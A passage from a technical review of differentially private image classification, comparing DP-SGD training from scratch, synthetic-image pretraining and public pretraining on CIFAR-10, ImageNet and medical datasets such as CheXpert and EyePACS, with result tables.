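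Hospitals can rarely collect that much more data, so Tramèr and Boneh turn to features learned from public data. Their linear model reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2 using features learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs.

### Better training methods

De and colleagues showed in 2022 that much of the remaining loss came from poor training settings. They started with a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a standard image network, without batch normalization. They then added one technique at a time at ε = 8 and measured accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images held out from training.

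| Technique added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (batches of 256) | 50.8% |
| Group normalization | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the weights over training | 79.7% |

Group normalization gives the largest gain, most of which recovers accuracy lost by removing batch normalization. Weight standardization is a related step that rescales each filter's weights instead of the activations.

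The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. Ordinary training uses one altered copy of an image per step, but this lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. De and colleagues average the gradients of each image's 16 copies and clip the average. Each original image still contributes one clipped gradient, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. Averaging the weights across steps doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because the privacy proof already allows for releasing the weights after every step.

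With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies per image, the 40-layer network reached 81.4% on the official test set at ε = 8. The best earlier result, from Klause and colleagues, was 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Shortly afterwards, they added their own normalization method to the newer techniques and reached 82.5%.

The two groups disagree about batch size. Tramèr and Boneh found nearly identical training curves for batches of 512 to 4,096 when they raised the learning rate in proportion, whereas De and colleagues saw steady gains up to 16,384. The difference may arise because Tramèr and Boneh kept the number of epochs fixed, while De and colleagues found that very large batches help only with more epochs.

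Better methods also changed which network size works best. The 40-layer network was slightly less accurate than a 16-layer version at ε = 1 (56.4% against 56.8%) but more accurate at ε = 8 (81.4% against 79.5%). At ε = 1, neither matched Tramèr and Boneh's small network on ScatterNet features, which gets 60.3%. Fixed features are still more accurate when the privacy budget is very small, because there are too few useful training steps to learn better ones.

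Some of the remaining gap comes from clipping. Without privacy, the 16-layer network exceeds 94% accuracy. With clipping but no noise, the method of De and colleagues reaches 88.9%, and with noise added for ε = 8 it reaches 79.5%. By this rough accounting, clipping lowers accuracy by at least 5 points and noise by another 9.

### ImageNet from scratch

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, is much harder for private training. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, trained two standard networks for ten epochs at a range of privacy budgets. The 18-layer ResNet-18 reached 3.7% accuracy at ε = 4.6, 6.9% at ε = 13.2 and 11.3% at ε = 71. The 50-layer ResNet-50 was less accurate at each of these budgets and overtook ResNet-18 only somewhere between ε = 10⁷ and ε = 10⁹, which is too large to give a meaningful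 privacy guarantee.

In their runs with almost no noise, the clipped ResNet-18 reached 56.4%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training of the same length. Clipping therefore lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 2 points, and noise caused nearly all of the collapse. Watson and colleagues found otherwise on CIFAR-10, so the relative harm of clipping and noise probably depends on the data and the settings.

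Larger batches and longer training reduced ε, but not nearly enough to give meaningful protection. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (2022) describes runs in which both the batch size and the number of epochs grew 64-fold. Accuracy stayed near 57% while ε fell from 980 million to 67,000.

De and colleagues reached their 32.4% at ε = 8 a few months after Kurakin and colleagues published their figures. They used a 50-layer network designed to work without batch normalization, batches 16 times as large as in the runs above, and four altered copies of each image. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 55.8% of images. They could run only a small search over settings, so the method may be able to do somewhat better.

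Sander and colleagues later raised the accuracy to 39.2% at the same ε, which is about half the accuracy of ordinary training. They used small-scale runs to choose the settings for the large one, which still took four days on 32 GPUs.

### Features learned from synthetic images

Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, replaced handcrafted features with features learned from images generated by random processes, such as an untrained image generator. These images contain blobs, textures and color gradients but no objects. Training on them raises no privacy question because they aren't derived from photographs or personal data. Researchers usually count this as training from scratch, although it is a form of pretraining with an extreme domain mismatch.

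The method has three phases:

1. Train the backbone on synthetic images without labels, so that it produces similar features for altered copies of the same image and different features for different images.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the head on the private data with a small part of the privacy budget.
3. Train the whole network on the private data with the rest of the budget.

The second phase protects what the backbone has learned. A head with random weights would send poor gradients into the backbone while DP-SGD adds noise to all of its weights, which could destroy useful features before the head improves. Skipping the phase lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 69.0% at ε = 1 but only from 85.3% to 84.5% at ε = 8.

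Training only the head is the better choice at extremely small privacy budgets. It gave 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, about what De and colleagues needed ε = 1 to reach. However, the frozen features limit it to 74.1% even without noise.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the three approaches at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Approach | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, small network on ScatterNet features | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | – | – |
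| De and colleagues, 40 layers, random start | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, 16 layers, synthetic images first | 72.3% | 77.3% | about 80% | 81.9% | 85.3% |

Starting from synthetic images instead of random weights added 2.7 points in training without noise and 12.5 points at ε = 1. Ganesh and colleagues had cited a similar difference in gains for a language task, but there the pretraining used real text. Here the starting weights contain only very general visual patterns, yet they recover a large part of the loss. Tang and colleagues also found that noisy runs fell behind noise-free runs at similar rates from either start, so the advantage comes almost entirely from the better starting point. This agrees with the learning-rate explanation of Tramèr and Boneh.

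Synthetic images were also at least as useful as a small set of real ones. Tang and colleagues compare their method with one by Nasr and colleagues that treats 4% of CIFAR-10, about 2,000 images, as public. Both reach about 72% accuracy at ε = 1, but at ε = 6 the method using synthetic images reaches 84.0% and the other 80.0%. Large sets of real photographs help far more, giving about 95% at ε = 1.

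On ImageNet, Tang and colleagues started with a transformer that other researchers had trained on images drawn by small graphics programs. They trained only a linear head on features from several of its layers and reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8 on a single GPU. This is level with the result of Sander and colleagues but took a tiny fraction of the compute. At ε = 1, the same approach reached 26.5%.

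The gain was smaller on DermaMNIST, the one medical dataset they tried, which contains small photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. The synthetic start raised accuracy from 69.0% to 71.8% at ε = 1, and from 77.3% to 79.3% with clipping but no noise. Unlike on CIFAR-10, the advantage was hardly larger with privacy than without it. About two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so a network that always gave that answer would score about 67%.

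### Work from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 results of Tang and colleagues remain a common reference point, and Mokhtari and colleagues still describe the Tang method as the state of the art on CIFAR-10 without pretraining. Other groups have improved on the results of De and colleagues by other methods. The review *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) credits Bao and colleagues with further records from a method that blends altered copies of the same image into new training examples.

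*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4, but under a weaker guarantee that protects the images and treats the labels as public. The method replaces the network's output probabilities for each image with a random draw from a distribution centered near them, and computes the loss from that draw. It adds no noise to the gradients, and it needs no clipping because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

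These figures are not comparable with those for DP-SGD, which protects both the image and the label. In a hospital the label is often the diagnosis, which may matter more to patients than the image. There is also reason to doubt that the guarantee covers the trained network, because the noise affects only the output probabilities, while the gradient of each weight also depends on the image's activations inside the network.

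In *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, Zhang (2026) reduces the number of weights being trained. The method trains all the weights privately for a short time, uses the noisy gradients to find the weights that matter most, and then trains only those. Choosing the weights this way adds no privacy loss because it uses only gradients that already contain noise.

Freezing weights removes their noise but also their share of the signal. Zhang shows that freezing helps in a single step when the squared length of the lost signal is smaller than that of the noise avoided. In one measurement, the 10% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 86.4% of the squared gradient length. Training only these weights would lose 13.6% of the squared signal length and avoid 90% of the squared noise length. This helps in a single step whenever the noise vector is longer than about 0.4 times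 the signal, a condition that private training of a large network easily meets.

The case is weaker over a whole run, because noise averages out across steps and a frozen weight never learns. The 86.4% also comes from gradients without noise, so a private selection will capture less. The gains in Zhang's experiments were largest when few weights remained in training and the short first phase ranked the weights reliably. Still, the measurement adds to the theory of Li and colleagues, whose evidence came only from fine-tuning, by showing that gradients can be concentrated in training from scratch too.

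Progress on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues repeated the sequence of techniques from De and colleagues at ε = 3, using a small network on ScatterNet features, and tested it on CIFAR-10 and EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. After they chose the best normalization, the remaining techniques raised AUROC on EyePACS only from 66.4 to 66.7. They conclude that methods tuned on CIFAR-10 do not reliably help elsewhere.

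In their own figures, the same techniques also added less than one point on CIFAR-10, so much of the gain De and colleagues saw may be specific to deep networks that learn from pixels.

On the EyePACS retinal photographs, fixed features outperformed training from scratch at ε = 8. The small network on ScatterNet features reached an AUROC of 67.4, compared with 64.0 for a linear head on features from synthetic images and 57.7 for a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch. But the Wide-ResNet reached only 62.0 without privacy, while the best published network, which started from ImageNet weights and was also trained without privacy, reached 95.1. Most of the shortfall therefore came from training from scratch, with 35,126 images and 20 epochs, rather than from privacy.

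## ImageNet experiments with publicly pretrained models

ImageNet has two uses in research on private training. Some researchers treat it as public data, pretrain a network on it and then fine-tune the network privately on a smaller dataset such as CIFAR-10. Others treat ImageNet as the sensitive dataset and pretrain on a larger collection of photographs. In both cases the researchers only simulate the sensitivity of the fine-tuning data. "Public" here means that the privacy guarantee does not cover the data, so public data may not be available to download. For example, JFT, the collection used for the best results, is an internal Google dataset.

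### ImageNet as the public dataset

Tramèr and Boneh reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with a linear classifier on ImageNet features. De and colleagues pretrained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and then fine-tuned all its layers with DP-SGD. Its accuracy was 94.8% at ε = 1 and 96.6% at ε = 8, compared with 56.4% and 81.4% for their 40-layer network trained from scratch. A good network trained from scratch without privacy gets a little above 95%, so pretraining recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to private training on this benchmark.

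Accuracy under private training depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained network. A 40-layer Wide-ResNet that reached 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet, against 62.4% for the 28-layer one, also did worse on CIFAR-10 at every ε. Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, trained only a head on the features of three pretrained networks. At ε = 1, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 90.4% with pretraining on ImageNet, 96.3% with ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, and 98.8% with a bigger network pretrained on JFT. At ε = 0.01, an extremely strict privacy budget, the best figures were 81.2%, 94.8% and 97.4%, so accuracy fell less with better features.

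### ImageNet as the private dataset

Kurakin and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories. They replaced its head with one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, froze three of its four groups of layers and trained the rest for 70 epochs in batches of 65,536. At ε = 10 it reached 47.9% accuracy. The abstract compares this with 75% without privacy, but that figure fits the larger ResNet-50. Their own ResNet-18 reached 70.8% when trained without privacy or pretraining.

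In a direct comparison with smaller batches, fine-tuning the whole pretrained network reached 37.7% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for training from scratch. Pretraining on scenes helped a lot, even though the ImageNet task is largely about animals and objects, but a wide gap to non-private accuracy remained.

De and colleagues closed most of the gap with much larger pretraining sets. JFT-300M holds about 300 million labeled photographs in 18,000 classes, and JFT-4B holds 4 billion in about 30,000. A 50-layer network pretrained on JFT-300M reached 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, and a 200-layer version reached 79.9%. Their best network, an NFNet-F3 pretrained on JFT-4B, reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5. The same network fine-tuned without privacy reached 88.5%. The private runs trained only the head, for 1,000 steps on batches of 262,144 images, each about a fifth of ImageNet.

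These experiments depend on removing ImageNet's images from the pretraining set, since any copy left in JFT would have no privacy protection. In an early version of their work, De and colleagues removed copies of ImageNet's validation images but not of its training images. Several results improved when they repeated the experiments with a corrected set. They suspect this is because the removal also discards low-quality images.

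Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, increased the size of the network and the pretraining set step by step. They used vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with only the head trained, at ε = 10 and a batch of about a million images. The middle column shows accuracy with the same batch size but without privacy, and the last column shows accuracy with ordinary training in batches of 512.

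| Network and pretraining set | Private | No privacy, same batch | No privacy, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, JFT-300M | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| ViT-L/16, JFT-300M | 77.3% | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| ViT-H/14, JFT-300M | 80.0% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| ViT-H/14, JFT-4B | 81.0% | 82.5% | 86.9% |

The gap between the first and last columns shrinks from 10.6 points to 5.9 as the network and the pretraining set grow. Most of the remaining gap comes from the batch size. With a million images per batch, ten epochs give only about a dozen updates, too few to train the head fully even without noise. Clipping and noise lower the largest networks' accuracy by about 1.5 points. But private training can't easily use smaller batches, because they increase the noise relative to the signal.

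Later in 2022, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues reached 88.0% accuracy at ε = 8 by replacing DP-SGD with a method designed for training a head. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports 88.5% at the same privacy budget. The next table compares the main ImageNet results.

| Pretraining set | Network | Batch | ε | Private accuracy | Without privacy |
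|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | ResNet-18 | 65,536 | 10 | 47.9% | 70.8% (from scratch) |
| JFT-4B | ViT-H/14 | all images | 4 | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| JFT-4B | NFNet-F3 | 262,144 | 0.5 | 83.8% | 88.5% |
| JFT-4B | NFNet-F3 | 262,144 | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| JFT-3B | ViT-G/14 | all images | 8 | 88.0% | 88.9% |

The rows differ in network, batch size and method as well as pretraining data, so the 40-point spread does not measure the effect of the data alone.

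### A head trained in one step

Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues reached the 81.7% accuracy in the table with a single update. They computed the gradient of the head over all 1.28 million ImageNet images, clipped it and added noise. Accuracy was the same for every ε from 4 to 10.

A single step works because of the starting point. The head begins with all weights at zero, so it gives every class the same score. For class j, the update then moves the weights in the direction

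(sum of the features of images in class j) − ½ · (sum of the features of all images).

Clipping only rescales each image's contribution. The second sum is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. The resulting classifier compares a new image's features with a noisy total of each class's features. This crude method works only if the pretrained backbone already places images of the same class close together.

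The learning rate hardly matters for this first step because it multiplies all scores equally. A head that starts with the usual random weights loses this advantage because the few noisy updates have to outweigh its arbitrary starting scores. When Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues switched to random starting weights in a ten-epoch run, accuracy fell from 81.0% to chance.

Using all the images in every step also avoids the common mismatch between sampling and privacy accounting, because there is no sampling.

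### Which weights to train

Head-only training adds the least noise and takes little compute. If researchers don't alter the images during training, they can run each one through the backbone once and reuse its stored features. However, the backbone cannot adapt to the new data.

After JFT pretraining, there was little reason to train more than the head on ImageNet. De and colleagues found that head-only training did slightly better than full fine-tuning at every network depth they tried. For the largest ViTs of Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other.

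On CIFAR the answer depended on the budget. De and colleagues report the following accuracies for the network pretrained on ImageNet.

| What trains | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, head only | 93.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, whole network | 94.8% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100, head only | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, whole network | 67.4% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

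CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes. At ε = 1 the noise is too strong for the whole network to learn these finer distinctions, so freezing the backbone works better. From ε = 2 upwards, adapting the backbone works better than freezing it.

The match between pretraining and target data also seems to matter. In the Places365 experiment, Kurakin and colleagues got 47.9% when they trained the last group of layers and the head, but only 38.0% when they froze all four groups. Features learned from Places365 apparently needed more adjustment than features learned from JFT.

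*Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (Gu, Kamath and Wu, 2023) sorts the methods between these two extremes into two groups. Some train a sparse subset of the existing weights, such as only the bias terms (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums) or only the first and last layers. Others, such as adapters and LoRA, freeze the existing weights and train small added parts. Gu and colleagues got better results from such methods in their own experiments, but they describe the wider evidence on whether training fewer weights improves accuracy as inconclusive. Li and colleagues' theory that the number of weights matters little would explain why.

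### Why least squares can beat logistic regression

Once the backbone is frozen, training the head is a small convex problem, so methods other than DP-SGD become practical. Logistic regression is usually the better classifier without privacy, but Mehta, Krichene and colleagues found that least squares often outperforms it under differential privacy.

Least squares fits the scores to target values of 0 and 1, and its solution has an exact formula. Let xᵢ be the feature vector of image i. The weights for class j are

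θⱼ = (Aⱼ + αG + λI)⁻¹ bⱼ,

where bⱼ is the sum of the feature vectors in class j, Aⱼ is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the images in class j, and G is the same sum over all images. The constants α and λ are settings, and I is the identity matrix. To make the solution private, the method clips each feature vector to a fixed length, adds Gaussian noise once to G and to every Aⱼ and bⱼ, and then solves the formula.

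An image with one label affects only G, one of the matrices Aⱼ and one of the vectors bⱼ, so the amount of noise does not grow with the number of classes. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so it needs repeated steps, each of which uses some of the privacy budget. Newton's method needs few steps because it also uses the curvature of the logistic loss. But that curvature depends on the current weights and differs by class, so the method has to add noise to a separate matrix for every class at every step. This noise grows with the square root of the number of classes, a factor of about 32 for ImageNet.

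The table gives ImageNet accuracy for heads trained on features from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Each entry uses the best number of epochs.

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, DP-SGD variant (Adam) | 22.1% | 62.3% | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| Logistic regression, Newton's method | 71.4% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Least squares | 71.5% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
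| Logistic regression with feature covariance | 72.5% | 76.3% | 77.1% | 77.1% |

The method in the last row produced the 88.0% result. It keeps the logistic loss but multiplies each noisy gradient by the inverse of a noisy version of G. This speeds up learning along directions in which the features vary little. G does not depend on the weights or the classes, so the same noisy copy can be used for the whole run.

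The advantage of least squares over the DP-SGD variant shrinks as the features improve. With JFT features, the two tied at 86.7% at ε = 8, though least squares was still 8.5 points ahead at ε = 0.1. The saving on classes would also be smaller for a hospital task, falling from a factor of 32 with 1,000 classes to about 2.2 with five findings.

### Do these benchmarks overstate the benefit?

In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) doubt that these results predict performance on sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical label in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognize cats and airplanes, so private training mainly teaches it to do so in small, blurry pictures. Sensitive records such as medical images are probably rare in public collections, so a network would have more left to learn from them during noisy private training. Tramèr and colleagues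 separately dispute that web data count as public.

Zero-shot results support this objection. CLIP models are trained on web images and their captions, and can classify an image by matching it to a written description, without training on the target dataset. One version pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion image–caption pairs, gets 93.5% on CIFAR-10. This is perfectly private (ε = 0) and only 1.3 points below what De and colleagues reached at ε = 1. On PCam, a set of lymph node tissue images labeled for tumors, Tramèr and colleagues cite a different CLIP model that scored 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

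They argue that the overlap is less of a problem in ordinary machine learning, because a benchmark like ImageNet can measure progress on the task itself, recognizing everyday objects. CIFAR-10's airplane images don't need privacy protection, so the dataset is useful to privacy research only as a substitute for other data, which it has to resemble in the relevant ways.

They also make the practical objection that the best results come from networks too large to run on a user's own device, so people may have to send their data to a cloud provider to benefit from a "private" model. For a hospital, this would mean sending patients' images to an outside company, which differential privacy does not prevent.

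A network that cannot perform a task zero-shot may still have useful features for it and lack only the right combination of them, so the objection does not show that pretraining fails on sensitive data.

### Private training on less familiar images

Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, tested this possibility with a CLIP network (ViT-B/32) pretrained on LAION-2B. They chose three datasets on which the network has low zero-shot accuracy: PCam and two sets of satellite images, fMoW (62 classes) and RESISC45 (45 classes). Satellite and other remote sensing images make up about 0.03% of LAION-2B.

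| Accuracy without privacy | PCam | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.2% | 1.6% | 56.3% |
| From scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Head only | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |

Under privacy budgets from ε = 0.3 to ε = 5, the pretrained network outperformed the one trained from scratch on all three datasets. At small ε, training from scratch reached only about 10% accuracy on the satellite images, and pretraining improved on this by up to 67 percentage points.

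On PCam, the only medical dataset, pretraining gained at most 4 points with privacy. Without privacy, a head on the pretrained features beat training from scratch by 5.3 points. Pretraining therefore helped about as much with privacy as without, and there is no sign that it recovered accuracy lost to DP-SGD. The large gains were on satellite images, which are rare on the web but are still color photographs of buildings, fields and roads.

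With differential privacy, training only the head beat full fine-tuning on all three datasets, by more than 50 points on RESISC45. Thaker and colleagues use this result to answer the worry about cloud providers, since training a head takes far less computing power. A hospital would still have to run each image through the backbone once.

The result may be largely due to their batch size of 32. A ViT-B/32 has about 88 million weights, so the noise in each update has a norm of about 290σC for the whole network, compared with 5σC for a head with 45 classes. De and colleagues used batches of thousands of images, and full fine-tuning often did better in their experiments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about full fine-tuning with well-chosen settings.

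Thaker and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear regression. They assume that each task, public or private, has its own vector of d regression weights, and that all these vectors lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, with k much smaller than d. The subspace can be estimated from public data on many tasks, but locating the private task's vector within it requires private data. The method projects the private data onto the subspace and runs differentially private regression there, so the number of private records it needs depends on k instead of d, apart from a term for errors in estimating the subspace.

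This explains how features can help when public data alone cannot solve the task. The explanation depends on the private task needing only directions that the public tasks also use. If diagnosing a disease depends on a pattern absent from the pretraining data, the projection discards it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mokhtari and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, responded to the call for better benchmarks by testing pretrained networks on the chest radiographs of CheXpert and the retinal photographs of EyePACS. One was a 28-layer Wide-ResNet pretrained on downsized ImageNet photographs, as in the CIFAR experiments of De and colleagues. Another was ViT-G/14, a much larger and newer CLIP network pretrained on LAION-2B. They kept it frozen and trained a small two-layer network on its features. Zero-shot, ViT-G/14 had an AUROC of 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7, practically chance, on EyePACS.

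| Test AUROC | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, head only | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, all layers | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert, frozen ViT-G/14 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, head only | 67.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
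| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, all layers | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| EyePACS, frozen ViT-G/14 | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

On CheXpert, ImageNet pretraining added only 0.3 points without privacy but 3.9 points at ε = 8, so it recovered some of the loss caused by private training, though about 5 points of that loss remained. On EyePACS, pretraining added more than 20 points both at ε = 8 and without privacy, so most of the gain was ordinary transfer learning.

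Full fine-tuning of the Wide-ResNet beat head-only training at every ε on both datasets, by up to 11.7 points on EyePACS. This contradicts the ranking of Thaker and colleagues, plausibly because the batches were larger, at 1,024 images. On CheXpert, a head trained on ImageNet features did worse than a linear classifier on handcrafted ScatterNet features, which reached 77.4 at ε = 1. Frozen features from everyday photographs suit radiographs poorly, even though training only a head requires little noise.

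Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that public pretraining helps more at larger ε, whereas Mehta, Krichene and colleagues had found that better pretraining helps more at smaller ε. Differences in the target data probably explain the disagreement. A few noisy steps are enough when the pretrained features already suit the task, as on CIFAR-10, but otherwise the network needs a large enough privacy budget to adapt them.

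Better results than these are possible. The table shows the CLIP features without normalization, and normalizing them raised the AUROC of a linear head on EyePACS from 66.5 to 72.0 at ε = 3. On CheXpert, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* had already reached 89.2 at ε = 8 with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, 6.6 points above the table's best result at that ε.

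Success at classification also doesn't guarantee success at other tasks. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) describes private fine-tuning of a pretrained image generator, using LoRA on a small set of flower photographs. The adaptation worked well without privacy, but with DP-SGD, training failed to converge at ordinary privacy budgets, and the images became acceptable only at extremely high ε.

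### Choosing the public data

If similarity matters, a hospital needs a way to measure it before using any of its privacy budget. Gu and colleagues compare datasets by the gradients they produce. Their method takes one batch of private images and one of public images, gives both random labels, and computes each image's gradient in the same network. It finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in each batch's gradients, and measures the angles between the subspaces that the two sets of directions span. The resulting distance is zero if the subspaces are the same and grows as they diverge.

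They tested the measure in two ways. One was gradient embedding perturbation, which uses public gradients to find a small subspace, so that DP-SGD can treat the part of each private gradient inside it separately from the rest. The other was a second phase of pretraining, in which a network with downloaded weights trains on a public dataset of the researcher's choice before private fine-tuning. The table shows AUROC on ChestX-ray14, which contains about 100,000 chest radiographs. The columns use different networks, so results are comparable only within a column.

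| Public dataset | Gradient embedding perturbation | Second pretraining phase, then LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from ChestX-ray14 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Another chest radiograph collection | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| None | 64.9 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 | 70.8 |

The measured distance ranked the three public datasets in the same order as the results did. Unsuitable data seriously harmed the first method, where CIFAR-100 lowered AUROC below chance, but it barely harmed the second, because private fine-tuning can still correct the starting weights. Good data also added little, with other chest radiographs giving a gain of about one point.

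A skin lesion dataset, HAM10000, gave a similar result with one network. Treating 300 of its 10,000 images as public raised AUROC from 85.4 to 87.1, while using CIFAR-100 as the public data lowered it to 84.9. The choice of public data mattered more with a vision transformer, which had an AUROC of 84.9 with the 300 lesion images and 77.1 with CIFAR-100.

Computing the distance leaks a little private information, because it uses gradients from a batch of private images. Gu and colleagues computed it without differential privacy in their experiments, arguing that researchers usually ignore similar leaks from tuning hyperparameters, but they also give a differentially private version. Their theorem links the distance to error only for gradient embedding perturbation with convex losses. The evidence that the distance predicts accuracy for pretraining followed by private fine-tuning is purely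 experimental.

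## Studies on hospital chest radiographs

Most of the medical evidence on private training comes from retrospective studies, which use radiographs that hospitals have already collected and labeled. Researchers train one network with DP-SGD and one without, then compare them on held-out images. They usually train the networks to detect common findings such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Some networks are pretrained on web photographs, others on radiographs from a different hospital. The reported loss of AUROC from private training ranges from less than one point to more than eleven.

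### An early result on a small cohort

In *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-11 network to recognize pneumonia in children's chest radiographs, using 4,389 images for training and 624 for testing. AUROC fell from 96.0 without differential privacy to 88.2 at ε = 2.69 and 84.8 at ε = 0.52. The team knew of no earlier medical image classifier with a published ε.

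The paper does not state the starting weights. The private and ordinary runs used different optimizers, and the private run used randomly altered images, which tend to lower accuracy under DP-SGD. Some of the 11-point loss may therefore come from the training settings.

In the same paper, private training reduced accuracy only slightly on a second task, outlining the liver in computed tomography (CT) images. A network trained on 5,184 images reached a Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the true outline from 0 to 100, of 94.3 with privacy and 95.0 without. The privacy budget was ε = 0.12 by one accounting method and 0.35 by another. The guarantee covers single images, although a CT scan produces many images of the same patient. One plausible reason for the small loss is that every pixel is labelled, so each image gives the network more information than a single yes-or-no label would.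 Ziller and colleagues say the influence of the task, the model and the training method remains unsettled.

### Starting from ImageNet photographs

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues tested generic pretraining on much larger cohorts. They pretrained NFNet-F0, an image network with 72 million weights and no batch normalization, on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21K. They then fine-tuned all its layers privately on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, another large American collection. The table shows AUROC averaged over 5 findings for CheXpert and 14 for MIMIC-CXR.

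| Collection | Training images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network, no privacy | Best published, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 223,000 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 259,000 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 |

At ε = 8, private training lowered scores by 0.7 points on CheXpert and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert figure is less certain because the official test set has only 668 images, compared with about 32,000 for MIMIC-CXR. The private networks scored about four points below the best published results, but most of that gap remains without privacy. The best CheXpert result, for example, combines several networks.

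These results are the strongest evidence against Tramèr and colleagues' objection that private fine-tuning succeeds only when the sensitive images resemble the pretraining images. Radiographs look nothing like ImageNet photographs, yet the private networks performed almost as well as the ordinary ones. However, the study included no radiograph network trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much pretraining on photographs contributed. Mokhtari and colleagues did train one on CheXpert, and found that ImageNet weights improved results by 3.9 points at ε = 8.

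Even with that gain, their network stayed well below the one from Berrada and colleagues, so the result depends on more than the type of pretraining data. Berrada and colleagues used a larger network, a larger version of ImageNet and batches of 4,096 images. With batches of about 128, ImageNet weights gave only 67.2 on CheXpert at ε ≤ 1 in the 2026 comparison by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. The large batches require a lot of computation. Private fine-tuning on CheXpert at ε = 8 took 42 hours on specialized hardware, and ordinary fine-tuning took about one hour.

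### Starting from another hospital's radiographs

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, used in-domain pretraining. Their dataset, UKA-CXR, contains 193,311 chest radiographs of 45,016 patients at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, and radiologists labeled every image. They pretrained a ResNet9 with 4.9 million weights, much smaller than the NFNet, without privacy on 210,652 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. They then fine-tuned it privately on 153,502 Aachen images.

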